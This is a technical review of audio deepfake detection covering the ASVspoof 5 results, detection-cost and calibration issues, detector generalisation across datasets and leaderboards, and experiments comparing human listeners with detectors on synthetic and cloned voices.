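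In the closed condition, teams could train only on the data the organisers supplied. In the open condition, they could add other data and pre-trained speech models, as long as neither overlapped with the speakers or recordings used to make the test set. Fifty-three teams took part. In a 2026 paper on the results, Wang and colleagues report that 27 of the entries in the closed condition beat the better baseline.

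That baseline was AASIST, with an EER of 29.1%. The other baseline, RawNet2, had 36.0%. Both designs had done well on earlier ASVspoof data, and here the organisers trained them on the new training set. The best closed entry reached 8.6%, and the best open entry reached 2.6% with six detectors built on wav2vec 2.0. An open entry that used no pre-trained model had an EER of 9.2% and came 26th of 34, which suggests much of the improvement came from pre-training.

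In the closed condition, MaryTTS, an old generator, caused more errors than any other attack, and two modern zero-shot systems caused the fewest. This may be because MaryTTS joins fragments of real recordings, which lack the traces that neural generators leave, and the closed teams had only neural fakes to train on. With pre-trained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning system that anyone can download.

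### The cost of each error

Earlier editions ranked detectors by EER or by a measure that also included the speaker-verification software. The detection cost function (DCF) that replaced them in the main contest of ASVspoof 5 is:

DCF = β · P(miss) + P(false alarm)

As always in the ASVspoof papers, a miss is a rejected real recording and a false alarm is an accepted fake. The weight β follows from three assumptions. Rejecting a real recording costs 1, accepting a fake costs 10, and 5% of recordings are fake. The average cost per recording is then

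1 × 0.95 × P(miss) + 10 × 0.05 × P(false alarm) = 0.95 · P(miss) + 0.50 · P(false alarm)

Dividing by 0.50 gives the formula above, with β = 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.90. The miss rate therefore counts nearly twice as much as the false-alarm rate. Accepting a fake is treated as ten times as harmful as rejecting a real recording, but there are 19 real recordings for every fake.

With this scaling, accepting everything gives a DCF of 1 and rejecting everything gives 1.90, so a useful detector has to score below 1. If 50 of 1,000 recordings are fake, accepting all 1,000 gives a total detection cost of 500. The best open entry, set to its equal error rate of 2.6%, would reject about 25 real recordings and accept one or two fakes, for a total detection cost of about 38.

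The result depends on the assumed share of fakes. If only one recording in 1,000 were fake and the other costs stayed the same, β would be about 100. A detector that rejected 2.6% of real recordings would then cost more than having no detector. A bank with few fraudulent callers would need a threshold that rejects far fewer real callers, which would let more fakes through.

The speaker-verification contest used a similar cost measure that also covers human impostors. The organisers' speaker-verification software distinguished customers from human impostors with an EER of about 5%, but its cost was 0.69 without a detector to stop the fakes. The best entry in the open condition had a cost of 0.08.

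### Thresholds chosen in advance

The organisers ranked entries by minimum DCF, the lowest DCF that any threshold would have given on the test recordings. As with the EER, they needed the correct labels to find that threshold. The actual DCF uses a threshold that the organisers fixed beforehand. If a detector's scores are true log-likelihood ratios, the best threshold depends only on β and is −log(1.90), or about −0.64. The detector should therefore accept a recording unless the evidence favours "fake" by more than 1.9 to 1.

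| Entry | Condition | EER | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | Closed | 36.0% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| AASIST (baseline) | Closed | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| T32, ranked first | Closed | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| T24, ranked third | Closed | 10.4% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| T45, ranked first | Open | 2.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| T27, ranked third | Open | 3.4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The winner of the open condition, T45, had an actual DCF of 1.00, the same as using no detector. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so every one was above the decision threshold of −0.64 and the system accepted every fake. Of the 34 open entries, 14 had an actual DCF of exactly 1. The challenge encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and the ranking did not penalise teams that submitted other kinds of scores.

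Calibration converts a detector's scores so that a threshold fixed in advance works as intended. It doesn't change how the detector ranks the recordings, so the minimum DCF stays the same. Wang and colleagues calibrated T45 by converting each score y into log(y / (1 − y)), and the system's detection cost fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. T27's team had already calibrated its scores with logistic regression.

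Minimum DCF is roughly like d′ for listeners, while actual DCF, like raw accuracy, also depends on how well the threshold was placed. A fair comparison would evaluate listeners and detectors either at their best thresholds or at thresholds they chose beforehand.

### Unseen generators and recordings from the internet

After the challenge, four of the five leading teams in the open condition ran their systems on other collections. Wang and colleagues gave them 3,000 real and 3,000 fake recordings from each collection. One was In-the-Wild, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022. It contains real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video platforms.

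| Test recordings | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone systems | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, online fakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The detectors did worse on fakes from 2015 and 2019 than on those from 2024, so newer, better voices alone don't explain the difficulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets. Each collection has different generators and different recordings of real people. ASVspoof 5 took its real speech from audiobook-style readings, while the earlier editions used studio recordings. A detector may fail on a new collection because it doesn't recognise the fakes, or because the real speech is unlike any it has learned from.

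A detector can also mistake genuine speech for fake when the audio has passed through a neural codec or speech-enhancement program, because some of these leave traces that resemble those of a speech generator. ASVspoof 5 counts speech as fake only if it came from text-to-speech or voice conversion, so a detector that relies only on such traces would flag some genuine recordings.

Speech DF Arena, a leaderboard set up by Dowerah and colleagues, tests detectors on 14 collections, including four ASVspoof test sets and In-the-Wild. It ranks the detectors by pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for the scores from all the collections. The average EER allows a different threshold for each collection, so it may hide shifts in a detector's scores from one collection to the next. A revision of the leaderboard raised the pooled EER of one commercial system, Whispeak, from 3.00% to 8.06%, but its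 average EER only from 3.05% to 3.17%.

Nearly all the open-source detectors on the first version of the leaderboard were trained on the 2019 challenge data. Lin and colleagues list these detectors' results beside those of newer systems, and a selection follows.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | All 14 sets, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 35.5% | 43.0% | 32.8% |
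| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 0.2% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 19.6% |
| Hiya | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Modulate | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

All five detectors score very well on the 2019 test. But on recordings from the internet, AASIST performs close to chance, while the three most recent systems have error rates of about 1%.

Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used the same large model throughout, help explain the improvement. Training it on 14 merged public collections of fakes gave a pooled EER of 7.2%. Drawing equally from each generator and each source of real speech lowered the EER to 6.5%, and adding five more collections of real speech lowered it to 5.4%. The largest drop, to 1.5%, came when they altered the training recordings to imitate noise, echoing rooms, compression and lost data packets.

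When they trained AASIST with the same recipe, its EER on In-the-Wild fell from 43.0% to 2.2%, but its EER on the 2019 test rose from 0.8% to 16.2%. A small network seems able to learn either a narrow test very well or a broad range moderately well.

Several of the 14 collections also supplied training data to Lin and colleagues, so part of their test uses familiar material. In-the-Wild is not on their list of training sources, so its 1.3% is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar recordings. The leading systems still have EERs of 5% to 12% on one difficult set from a Chinese challenge.

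By 19 August 2026, Modulate's *deepfake detection* (2026) listed the company's system first on the leaderboard, with an average EER of 1.10%. Lin and colleagues' system had a slightly higher average, 1.24%, but a lower pooled EER. According to the same page, the leaderboard does not test live streaming, or languages other than English and Mandarin. Speech DF Arena announced in April 2026 that it was pausing submissions while its organisers prepared new test sets, so the ranking may change considerably.

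Two other tests use newer fakes. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that open-source detectors lost about half their AUROC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of audio that circulated in 2024. A drop that large would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. They also describe a leaderboard by Podonos, whose October 2026 edition contains 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and the rest made by about 25 current speech generators. Podonos keeps the labels and the full list of generators private, so nobody can tune a detector to them.

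Two models by the company Neural Defend came first, each with three errors in 4,524 clips (99.93% accuracy). Thirteen of the 28 systems were at least 95% accurate. AASIST with its 2019 training was 48% accurate. Neural Defend's larger model also has an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, compared with 2.6% for the 2024 winner, so even the newest challenge scores quickly became outdated. A study that compares people with "a detector" may therefore be using one that performs near chance or one that is almost never wrong.

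Podonos scores each system at the threshold its maker ships, so the results also depend on calibration. Hive's detector flagged 2.4% of real clips as fake but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender's missed 3.6% of the fakes but flagged 53.7% of the real clips, and it declined to judge about a sixth of the recordings. A different threshold might have improved both detectors' results, but Podonos publishes no EER that would show by how much.

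The real clips come from three public collections, mostly of people reading aloud. Developers often train detectors on these or similar recordings, so a bank can't use a false-positive rate of 0.1% on them to predict how often the same detector would flag a customer calling from a noisy street.

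## Experiments that test people and detectors on the same recordings

A detector that is nearly perfect on one collection of recordings may do no better than guessing on another, so a comparison with people means little unless both judge the same clips. Researchers have published at least five large experiments of this kind since 2019. Detectors beat people by more than 20 percentage points in some comparisons, while people did as well or better in others. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the fakes, the detectors' training data, and the scoring.

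People's scores vary less. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 listening studies and found that many reported accuracies between 60% and 80%.

### Which fakes fool people and which fool software

The organisers of the 2019 ASVspoof challenge ran the earliest of the five experiments, described in *ASV spoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019). They recruited 1,145 people online and asked them to imagine working in a bank's call centre, where they had to accept human customers and flag suspicious calls. The instructions warned that real customers would complain if a listener judged almost everything to be artificial. Listeners heard one recording at a time, could replay it, and rated it from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a human). About 28% of the recordings were fakes, made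 by the 13 generators in the challenge's test set (A07 to A19). Each generator's recordings received about 1,200 ratings.

On the same page, listeners also compared two recordings and rated how likely they were to be from the same speaker. They were instructed to answer "different speaker" if a recording sounded artificial, so this task mixes judgments of who is speaking with judgments of whether the voice is human.

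Some generators were much more convincing than others. A10 combined Tacotron with WaveRNN, a neural vocoder, and listeners could barely tell its speech from real recordings of the same people. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how much they resembled the target speaker (p = 0.81). For how human they sounded, the p-value was 0.012, which they call marginally significant before concluding that the speech was indistinguishable from real speech. Most researchers would count 0.012 as significant, so listeners probably did hear a small difference. A11 used the same acoustic model with an older method of turning the spectrogram into sound, and listeners detected it far more easily, so that last step seems to have mattered a great deal.

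The organisers also ran two baseline detectors and their speaker-verification software on these generators. Both detectors were of the older, feature-based type.

| Generator | How it produces the sound wave | Listeners | EER of the two baseline detectors | EER of speaker verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | Neural vocoder | Close to guessing | 15.2% and 19.0% | 57.7% |
| A11 | Older vocoder (Griffin-Lim) | Caught it much more easily | 0.1% and 0.1% | 59.6% |
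| A13 | Filters an existing waveform | Caught it easily | 26.2% and 9.6% | 46.8% |
| A17 | Filters an existing waveform | Caught it easily | 19.6% and 7.7% | 3.9% |

A13 and A17 were hard for the detectors to catch but easy for the listeners. Wang and colleagues attribute the detectors' difficulty to the training data, which included fakes made with an acoustic model like A17's but none that used the same filtering method to produce the sound wave. A17 would have been a poor tool for fraud, because the speaker-verification software distinguished its output from the real customer's voice almost as well as it distinguished other people's voices, for which the EER was 2.5%. An attack can therefore be among the hardest to detect automatically and still pose little danger to a bank that also checks the speaker's identity.

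Wang and colleagues published the listeners' results as curves plotting one error rate against the other. The curves show which fakes fooled people, but the paper gives no overall human score to compare with the two detectors' EERs on the whole test set.

### A web game in which silence gave the fakes away

Müller, Markert and Böttinger (2021) built an online game from the same 13 generators and describe it in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. After each clip, players see the correct answer and a detector's verdict. The paper's first version covers 200 players and 8,967 rounds. A workshop version with the same title by Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2022) covers 410 players and 13,229 rounds, and the latest version covers 472 players and 14,912 rounds.

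In the first version, the detector beat the players on every generator except A17. The players found A10 by far the hardest to detect, but caught A13 more than 95% of the time. These results match those of the call-centre test, although most of the players lived in Germany and the detector was a small neural network of a different design. Müller and colleagues concluded that people and detectors complement each other, because each did well where the other failed.

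The game gave the detector an advantage over players. After the first 25 rounds, the software set the detector's threshold to the point where its two error rates were equal, using the correct answers to every clip anyone had played so far, while players could learn only from their own rounds.

The recordings also gave the detector a less obvious advantage. In the 2019 challenge data, the silence before and after the words tends to differ in length between real and fake clips. A neural network can learn this difference during training, although it has nothing to do with how the voice sounds, and few people would think to time the silence. In the latest version of the paper, the detector scored 95% and the players 80% while this cue was available. After Müller and colleagues removed it, the average gap was just under ten points.

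The current version describes people and the detector as performing similarly, "at least under realistic settings", and as sharing the same strengths and weaknesses, which is close to the opposite of the first version's conclusion. The detector seems to have changed between versions, so the silence may not account for the whole difference in results. Even so, a ten-point lead is still a difference, and at least part of the original lead came from a cue that would not help against a fraudster who trims or pads the audio.

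Müller and Choong still cite the older 2021 scores of 95.5% for the detector and 72.8% for the players, but neither number appears in the text of the latest version. The 95.5% is so close to the detector's score with the silence intact that it probably reflects that advantage.

Players who completed at least 20 rounds improved with practice, from 67% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 80% afterwards, and then stopped improving. They received the correct answer after every clip, feedback that someone taking a suspicious phone call doesn't get.

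### Single clips, matched pairs and crowds

Mai and colleagues gave their listeners no feedback, and accuracy did not change between the first question and the twentieth. Listeners who replayed the clips more often or spent longer on the task did at most very slightly better. English and Mandarin speakers did about equally well.

People who judged single clips gave 5,120 answers, of which 70.35% were correct. They caught 73.0% of the fakes and called 32.2% of the real clips fake. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.07 and a slight lean towards "fake" (c = −0.08). Listeners who heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence identified the fake 85.59% of the time.

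Part of that 15-point improvement would have occurred with any two clips, because a d′ of 1.07 predicts about 78% accuracy on pairs. To reach 85.59% from the change of format alone, listeners would have needed a d′ of about 1.5 on single clips. The estimate of 1.07 may be somewhat too low, because it pools people who differed in how suspicious a clip had to sound before they called it fake. Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.07 and 1.5, so the matching sentence itself probably helped. When the same speaker says the same words in both clips, a listener can attribute an odd pause or stress to the machine, whereas with a single clip they have to guess whether the speaker always talks that way.

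People who answer the phone will almost never have a genuine recording of the same sentence for comparison, as Mai and colleagues point out. The 85.59% accuracy they measured when listeners could compare the two is closer to a best case for attentive listeners than to an estimate of accuracy on phone calls.

Half of the participants heard five labelled fakes before they started, while the others did a writing task. The training raised scores by an average of 3.8 points on a scale that weights each answer by the listener's confidence. A confident correct answer earns nearly the full mark, a confident mistake earns almost nothing, and a guess earns half. Mai and colleagues estimate that trained listeners scored 52 on this scale for a single clip of average length, which they describe as slightly above chance. That score is different from accuracy, as about 70% of the answers were right. The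 gain in the AUROC of the listeners' ratings was also small, from 73.83% without training to 75.54% with it.

Listeners' explanations suggest why examples helped so little. Listeners mentioned the same features whether they were right or wrong, mainly pauses, intonation, pronunciation and speed. Knowing that fake speech can have unnatural pauses is of limited use to someone who also hears them in real speech.

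Averaging people's answers helped much more than training them. Mai and colleagues averaged the confidence-weighted scores for each clip, which gave an AUROC of 95.51% for untrained listeners and 94.04% for trained ones. About 140 untrained listeners each judged 20 of the 100 clips, so only roughly 28 of them judged each clip.

If those 28 people had made their mistakes independently, averaging their judgments should have raised the AUROC above 99.9%. The shortfall means some clips fooled many people at once, and adding listeners would not correct those errors.

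Mai and colleagues trained two kinds of detector, both with a neural network design that the ASVspoof organisers had used as a baseline in 2021. They trained the "in-domain" detectors on other sentences by the same two speakers and on fakes made by VITS, the generator used in the test. These detectors had an AUROC of 100%. They trained the "out-of-domain" detectors on other collections, ASVspoof data for English and FAD for Mandarin, and these had an AUROC of 25.31%.

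An AUROC of 25% means the detectors rated a random real clip as more suspicious than a random fake about three times out of four. A detector that had learned nothing relevant would score near 50%, so these must have responded to a real difference between the two kinds of clip, but in the wrong direction. Reversing their scores would give an AUROC of 74.69%, about the same as a listener's. Perhaps they had learned to treat certain recording conditions as signs of a fake, and the real clips in this test happened to have more of them.

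Nobody could know that the scores needed reversing without labelled clips from the new source, so reversing them is not a practical fix. A bank that used such a detector without modification would block mostly genuine customers.

Mai and colleagues conclude from these results that people cope better than detectors with unfamiliar conditions. The experiment supports this for two detectors of a 2021 design, trained on a narrow range of data. Lin and colleagues later removed much of the same weakness from AASIST, another small network, by training it on broader data, so narrow training was probably the main problem here too.

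Blind and sighted listeners also outperformed current detectors in a study by Han, Mitra and Billah (2024), *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*. According to Gohsen and colleagues, accuracy in that study was only about 50% to 60%, so the detectors were evidently very poor on those recordings.

### Mistakes in opposite directions

*Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) compared people and detectors clip by clip to see whether they fail on the same clips, which total scores don't show. The researchers recruited 1,212 Americans with English as their first language and asked them to wear headphones. Each person judged 20 clips from one of three public collections as "human" or "computer generated". The researchers avoided the word "deepfake" because they thought it might bias the answers. Three people judged every clip, and the majority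 answer counted.

The collections differ in their speakers and in how their fakes were made. WaveFake has one female reader, and its real and fake clips use the same sentences. ASVspoof 2021 has many unfamiliar speakers and more than 100 generators. FakeAVCeleb has celebrity speakers, and one older tool made all of its cloned voices.

| Collection | Average listener, accuracy | Vote of three: fakes caught | Vote of three: real clips accepted | Vote of three: accuracy | Average detector, accuracy |
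|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake | 65% | 62% | 77% | 70% | 74% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 71% | 67% | 85% | 76% | 78% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 81% | 76% | 97% | 86% | 74% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 73% for people is lower than the average of the 70%, 76% and 86% in the table. It appears to come from results that Warren and colleagues weighted by the share of fakes in each full collection, which is 97% for ASVspoof 2021. People often mistake fakes for real speech, so this weighting lowers their score. The same answers would give higher accuracy if most clips were real.

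The researchers trained four detectors on each collection and tested them on other clips from the same collection. They compared people's results with the average of the four detectors, which included one modern system built on wav2vec 2.0 and three older designs. The table therefore compares people with a typical detector of the time, and the best of the four may have done considerably better.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people tend to miss fakes while detectors tend to reject real speech. In their counts for the 3,400 ASVspoof 2021 clips, the listeners' vote caught 67.5% of the fakes and flagged 14.6% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of 1.51 and a lean towards "real" (c = 0.30). The average detector caught 83.8% of the fakes and flagged 28.4% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of 1.56 and a lean towards "fake" (c = −0.21). The listeners and the average detector were therefore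 about equally good at separating real from fake, and nearly all of the difference between them was in how readily they labelled clips fake.

The detectors' bias toward labeling recordings fake is easy to change by moving the threshold. It may come from training on collections such as WaveFake, where 89% of the recordings are fake. Listeners can change their criterion too, but people told to be more suspicious would also reject more real callers.

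Warren and colleagues sorted about 21,000 of the listeners' explanations for their answers into eight categories. The most common was prosody, at 22%, and more than a third of the explanations were general impressions that a voice sounded robotic or human. Listeners often accepted a fake because they heard breathing or because it seemed natural. Several thought that computers could not produce accents. One participant changed their mind during the test, after an Irish accent made them doubt that accents indicated a human speaker.

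When people caught fakes that the detectors had missed, they most often said that the voice was robotic or the recording was of poor quality. But when listeners called a genuine recording robotic, they misjudged it more often than not. Some listeners also explained away odd-sounding fakes as the result of a filter, a bad microphone or a newsreader's flat delivery.

### Growing distrust or a harder test

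Müller and Choong repeated the web game in 2025 and 2026 with 138 generators and 1,768 players, who gave 35,532 answers. They claim that people are as good at spotting fakes as in 2021 but have become more sceptical of real speech.

| | 2021 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
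| Response bias c | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Rounds per player | 32 | 20 |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from the percentages in the first two rows. They do not support the claim that scepticism is the main change. Players who had only become more suspicious would have called more clips of both kinds fake. If d′ had stayed at 1.21, the players who wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real clips in 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught only 71.2%.

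Players with a d′ of 0.92 and no bias would correctly identify about 68% of real clips. The fall in accuracy on real clips from 72.7% to 68% therefore reflects a weaker ability to tell real from fake. The remaining fall to 64.1%, which is less than half of the total drop, reflects a greater readiness to say "fake".

Several other things changed between the two games, including the source of the real clips. The 2021 game used clean studio recordings from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. The 2026 game used clips from LJSpeech (one woman reading from books) and from ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild, whose recording conditions vary much more. Noise and compression can make real speech sound artificial, and some of Warren and colleagues' participants thought background noise came from a computer. The lower accuracy on real clips may be partly due to these recordings rather than a change in the players.

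Müller and Choong also kept everyone who had played at least five rounds, while the earlier study required ten, so the average player in 2026 had less practice. Accuracy rose with practice, from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. Beginners in 2021 also scored 67% in their first ten rounds, so the two groups may have started at about the same level.

Other studies don't show people becoming steadily more suspicious. Mai and colleagues' listeners leaned slightly towards "fake" in 2023, while Warren and colleagues' leaned towards "real" in all three collections a year later. Müller and Choong themselves cite work by San Segundo and colleagues in which listeners tended to answer "real". These studies differed in the wording of the question, the share of fakes and the listeners' backgrounds, and any of these differences could outweigh a change over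 a few years. Players of a game in which half the clips are fake also have good reason to be suspicious, and we can't tell from their answers how far they trust a voice on the phone.

A firmer result of the 2026 game is that fakes from some kinds of generator are much harder to catch than fakes from others. The table gives the share of fakes that players caught and a d′ calculated with the same 35.9% false-alarm rate on real clips.

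| Type of generator | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Codec language models | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older text-to-speech of the Tacotron type | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching models | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5 fakes | 85.9% | 1.44 |

Müller and Choong regard the finding on commercial services and codec language models, the systems a fraudster can most easily get, as the more worrying one about fakes. The nearly unchanged average of 71.2% does not show this. People found the ASVspoof 5 fakes the easiest of these types to detect, although the challenge's baseline detectors did badly on them.

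According to the abstract, the detector had "over 94.5% accuracy across all conditions", but 94.5% is an average. Its accuracy was 83.7% on codec language models, 84.7% on diffusion models, and over 99% on four of the ten types. The researchers built the detector themselves, using a wav2vec 2.0 model with AASIST on top, and trained it on a mixture of public and internal data. They don't say how many of the 138 generators were in that data. The detector's accuracy on generators from its training data would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

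Müller also works for Resemble AI, as the paper discloses. The company sells synthetic voices, and its system is among the commercial services in the test. The affiliation is no reason to doubt the numbers, but an independent group would be better placed to compare commercial products and test the detector.

### How far errors overlap and what combining achieves

If people and detectors fail on different clips, combining them might work better than using either alone. In Warren and colleagues' counts for ASVspoof 2021, the listeners' vote and the average detector were both right on 60% of the clips and both wrong on 6%. On the remaining third, only one was right.

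If their errors were independent, the listeners' vote and the detector would both have been wrong on about 160 of the 3,400 clips. They were both wrong on 214, so some clips are hard for both, but most mistakes are not shared. Choosing the correct answer every time the two disagreed would give 94% accuracy. No method can do this, and simple rules for choosing between them achieve little of the possible improvement.

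| Rule for calling a clip fake | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' vote says fake | 67.5% | 14.6% | 76.4% | 1.51 |
| Average detector says fake | 83.8% | 28.4% | 77.7% | 1.56 |
| Either says fake | 93.8% | 36.6% | 78.6% | 1.88 |
| Both say fake | 57.5% | 6.4% | 75.6% | 1.71 |

Warren and colleagues did not test a combination of people and detector, so the last two rows are calculated from the published counts. Combining them clearly improves d′ but barely changes accuracy, because each rule strongly biases the answers, toward "fake" in the third row and toward "real" in the fourth. With a well-placed threshold, a d′ between 1.7 and 1.9 would give an accuracy of roughly 80% to 83%. Placing the threshold well would require graded scores from the detector and confidence ratings from the people.

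Warren and colleagues discuss how such rules would work in a call centre. If a detector screens every call, staff may receive so many false warnings that they stop paying attention. If staff listen first and send only suspicious calls to the detector, it never checks the fakes they believed. The second arrangement corresponds to the last row of the table, where more than two fifths of the fakes get through.

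The overlap also depends on the generator. In the 2026 game, commercial services were the hardest for people, while the detector was more than 90% accurate on them. Diffusion models were difficult for the detector. Codec language models were difficult for both, which is a problem for any combination of the two, since these models dominate open-source speech synthesis. Müller and Choong (2026) suggest sending the clips on which the detector is uncertain to human reviewers, but they did not test this. Others could now do so, at least in simulation, because the page that accompanies their data, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, has a file that lists the player's answer, the detector's verdict and the truth for every round.

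None of the five experiments showed people a detector's verdict before they decided. Mai and colleagues cite the 2021 game as evidence that feedback from a detector improves human performance. However, the game showed the verdict only after the player had answered, along with the correct answer, so players may have learned from the correct answers instead.

The best-known test of showing people a detector's prediction used video. Groh and colleagues, as summarised by Müller and colleagues, ran three online studies with 15,016 participants in total. People and the leading detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Participants' answers improved when they saw the detector's prediction, but got worse if the prediction was wrong.

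## Listening experiments with current voice clones

The fakes that Müller and Choong's players found hardest to detect came from commercial services, which almost anyone can pay to use. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A magician made the recording with ElevenLabs for a $150 fee. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested how well attentive listeners detect clones from the same company when they don't know the speaker.

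The study began with 220 Americans who recorded themselves through a web page, sometimes reading sentences aloud and sometimes answering open questions. ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool was used to clone each voice from two recordings and generate speech from the transcripts of the others, so every real clip had a clone with the same words. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the longest was 53 seconds. After attention checks, 604 listeners remained, and each did one of two tasks.

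### Sounding like the speaker and sounding human

In the identity task, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. For pairs of different people, a speaker-recognition model had picked the most similar voice in the collection.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers (median listener) |
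|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |
| A real clip and a clone of another speaker | 4% |

The paper rounds the figure for clones to about 80%. Only 27% of listeners accepted every clone, compared with 59% who accepted every real pair, so the clones were good but some listeners noticed a difference.

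Tang and Groh found that listeners matched clones from another company, Cartesia, to the real speaker only 59% of the time, but most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the real recordings. Tang and Groh's came from separate interviews and podcasts, and listeners matched even two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time. Barrington's speakers made all their recordings for one project, which is closer to Tang and Groh's pairs from a single recording (matched 91% of the time). In both studies, listeners matched a clone to its speaker 10 to 17 percentage points less often than they matched another real recording of the same person.

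The choice of company also matters, and the system that sounds more human can sound less like the target. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a paper on a newer cloning system, reports that listeners preferred ElevenLabs' current v4 model to Cartesia's on every aspect of quality but gave Cartesia 62% of their votes for likeness to the target.

The other 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study heard two labelled examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, so they mistook about two in five clones for real voices. These scores give a d′ of about 0.7, which is better than chance, and a very slight bias towards answering "real". About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

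### Longer clips and unscripted speech

Listeners judged longer clips more accurately. Accuracy also depended on whether the speaker was reading from a script, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. According to the text, unscripted clips were easier to judge, while the table gives a coefficient of +0.311 for "Scripted (vs Unscripted)", which would normally mean that scripted clips were easier. The table for the identity task has the same mismatch with the text.

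The text is probably right and the labels reversed. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners and 25 new clips, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted speech, 56.7% for scripted speech, and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. In the main experiment, six recordings were identified correctly by everyone who heard them, and five of those were unscripted. If the labels are reversed, a listener who is right about 60% of the time on scripted clips would be right about 67% of the time on unscripted ones.

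The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues ran the follow-up to find out whether length or spontaneity was responsible. The results did not settle the question, because length and scripting were still correlated in the new clips and neither effect was significant in a model that included both. The researchers report a significant correlation of 0.245 between a clip's length and how many people judged it correctly. If that is based on 25 clips, chance alone would produce a correlation as large about a quarter of the time, so the reported p-value below 0.001 looks far too low.

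The researchers suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep the conversation going with open-ended questions. This seems sensible against a machine that reads out text, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. To make the unscripted clones, the researchers transcribed real answers with Whisper, a speech recogniser that often leaves out "um" and false starts, so the clones may have lost some of the hesitations that the real clips kept. A fraudster who talks through voice conversion would still hesitate naturally.

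Detection may also depend on what the speaker says. Gohsen and colleagues mention an experiment by Watson and colleagues in which people recognised synthetic speech more easily when it contained complex material, such as tongue twisters.

### Clones compared with generic AI voices

People sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices. They recorded 40 people reading and made two kinds of synthetic voice with ElevenLabs. The clones imitated the 40 speakers, using about four minutes of audio from each. For the generic voices, which imitated nobody in particular, the researchers specified only sex, age and accent. Each voice spoke one sentence, and groups of 50 British listeners judged whether each clip was human or AI-generated.

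| Clips in the experiment | Human recordings called human | Generic AI voices called human | Clones called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | 41% | – |
| Human and cloned | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three kinds | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could usually tell the generic voices from people, with a d′ of 1.30 in the experiment that had no clones. They could barely tell the clones from people, with a d′ of 0.10 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. The paper also gives a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the experiment with all three kinds of voice, but this can't be right. An unbiased listener with a d′ that high would answer correctly more than 90% of the time, whereas the rates in the last row of the table imply a d′ of about 0.9.

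Overall, the clones did not sound more human than the recordings of real people. Some clones were rated more real than recordings of the same speaker, but each comparison rests on one sentence per voice, and some such reversals would occur by chance. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that some evaluations of speech systems have scored synthetic speech higher for naturalness than recorded speech. Listeners in such tests usually rate short, isolated sentences on a five-point scale, and they can rate a polished machine voice above a mumbling person without believing that the machine voice is human.

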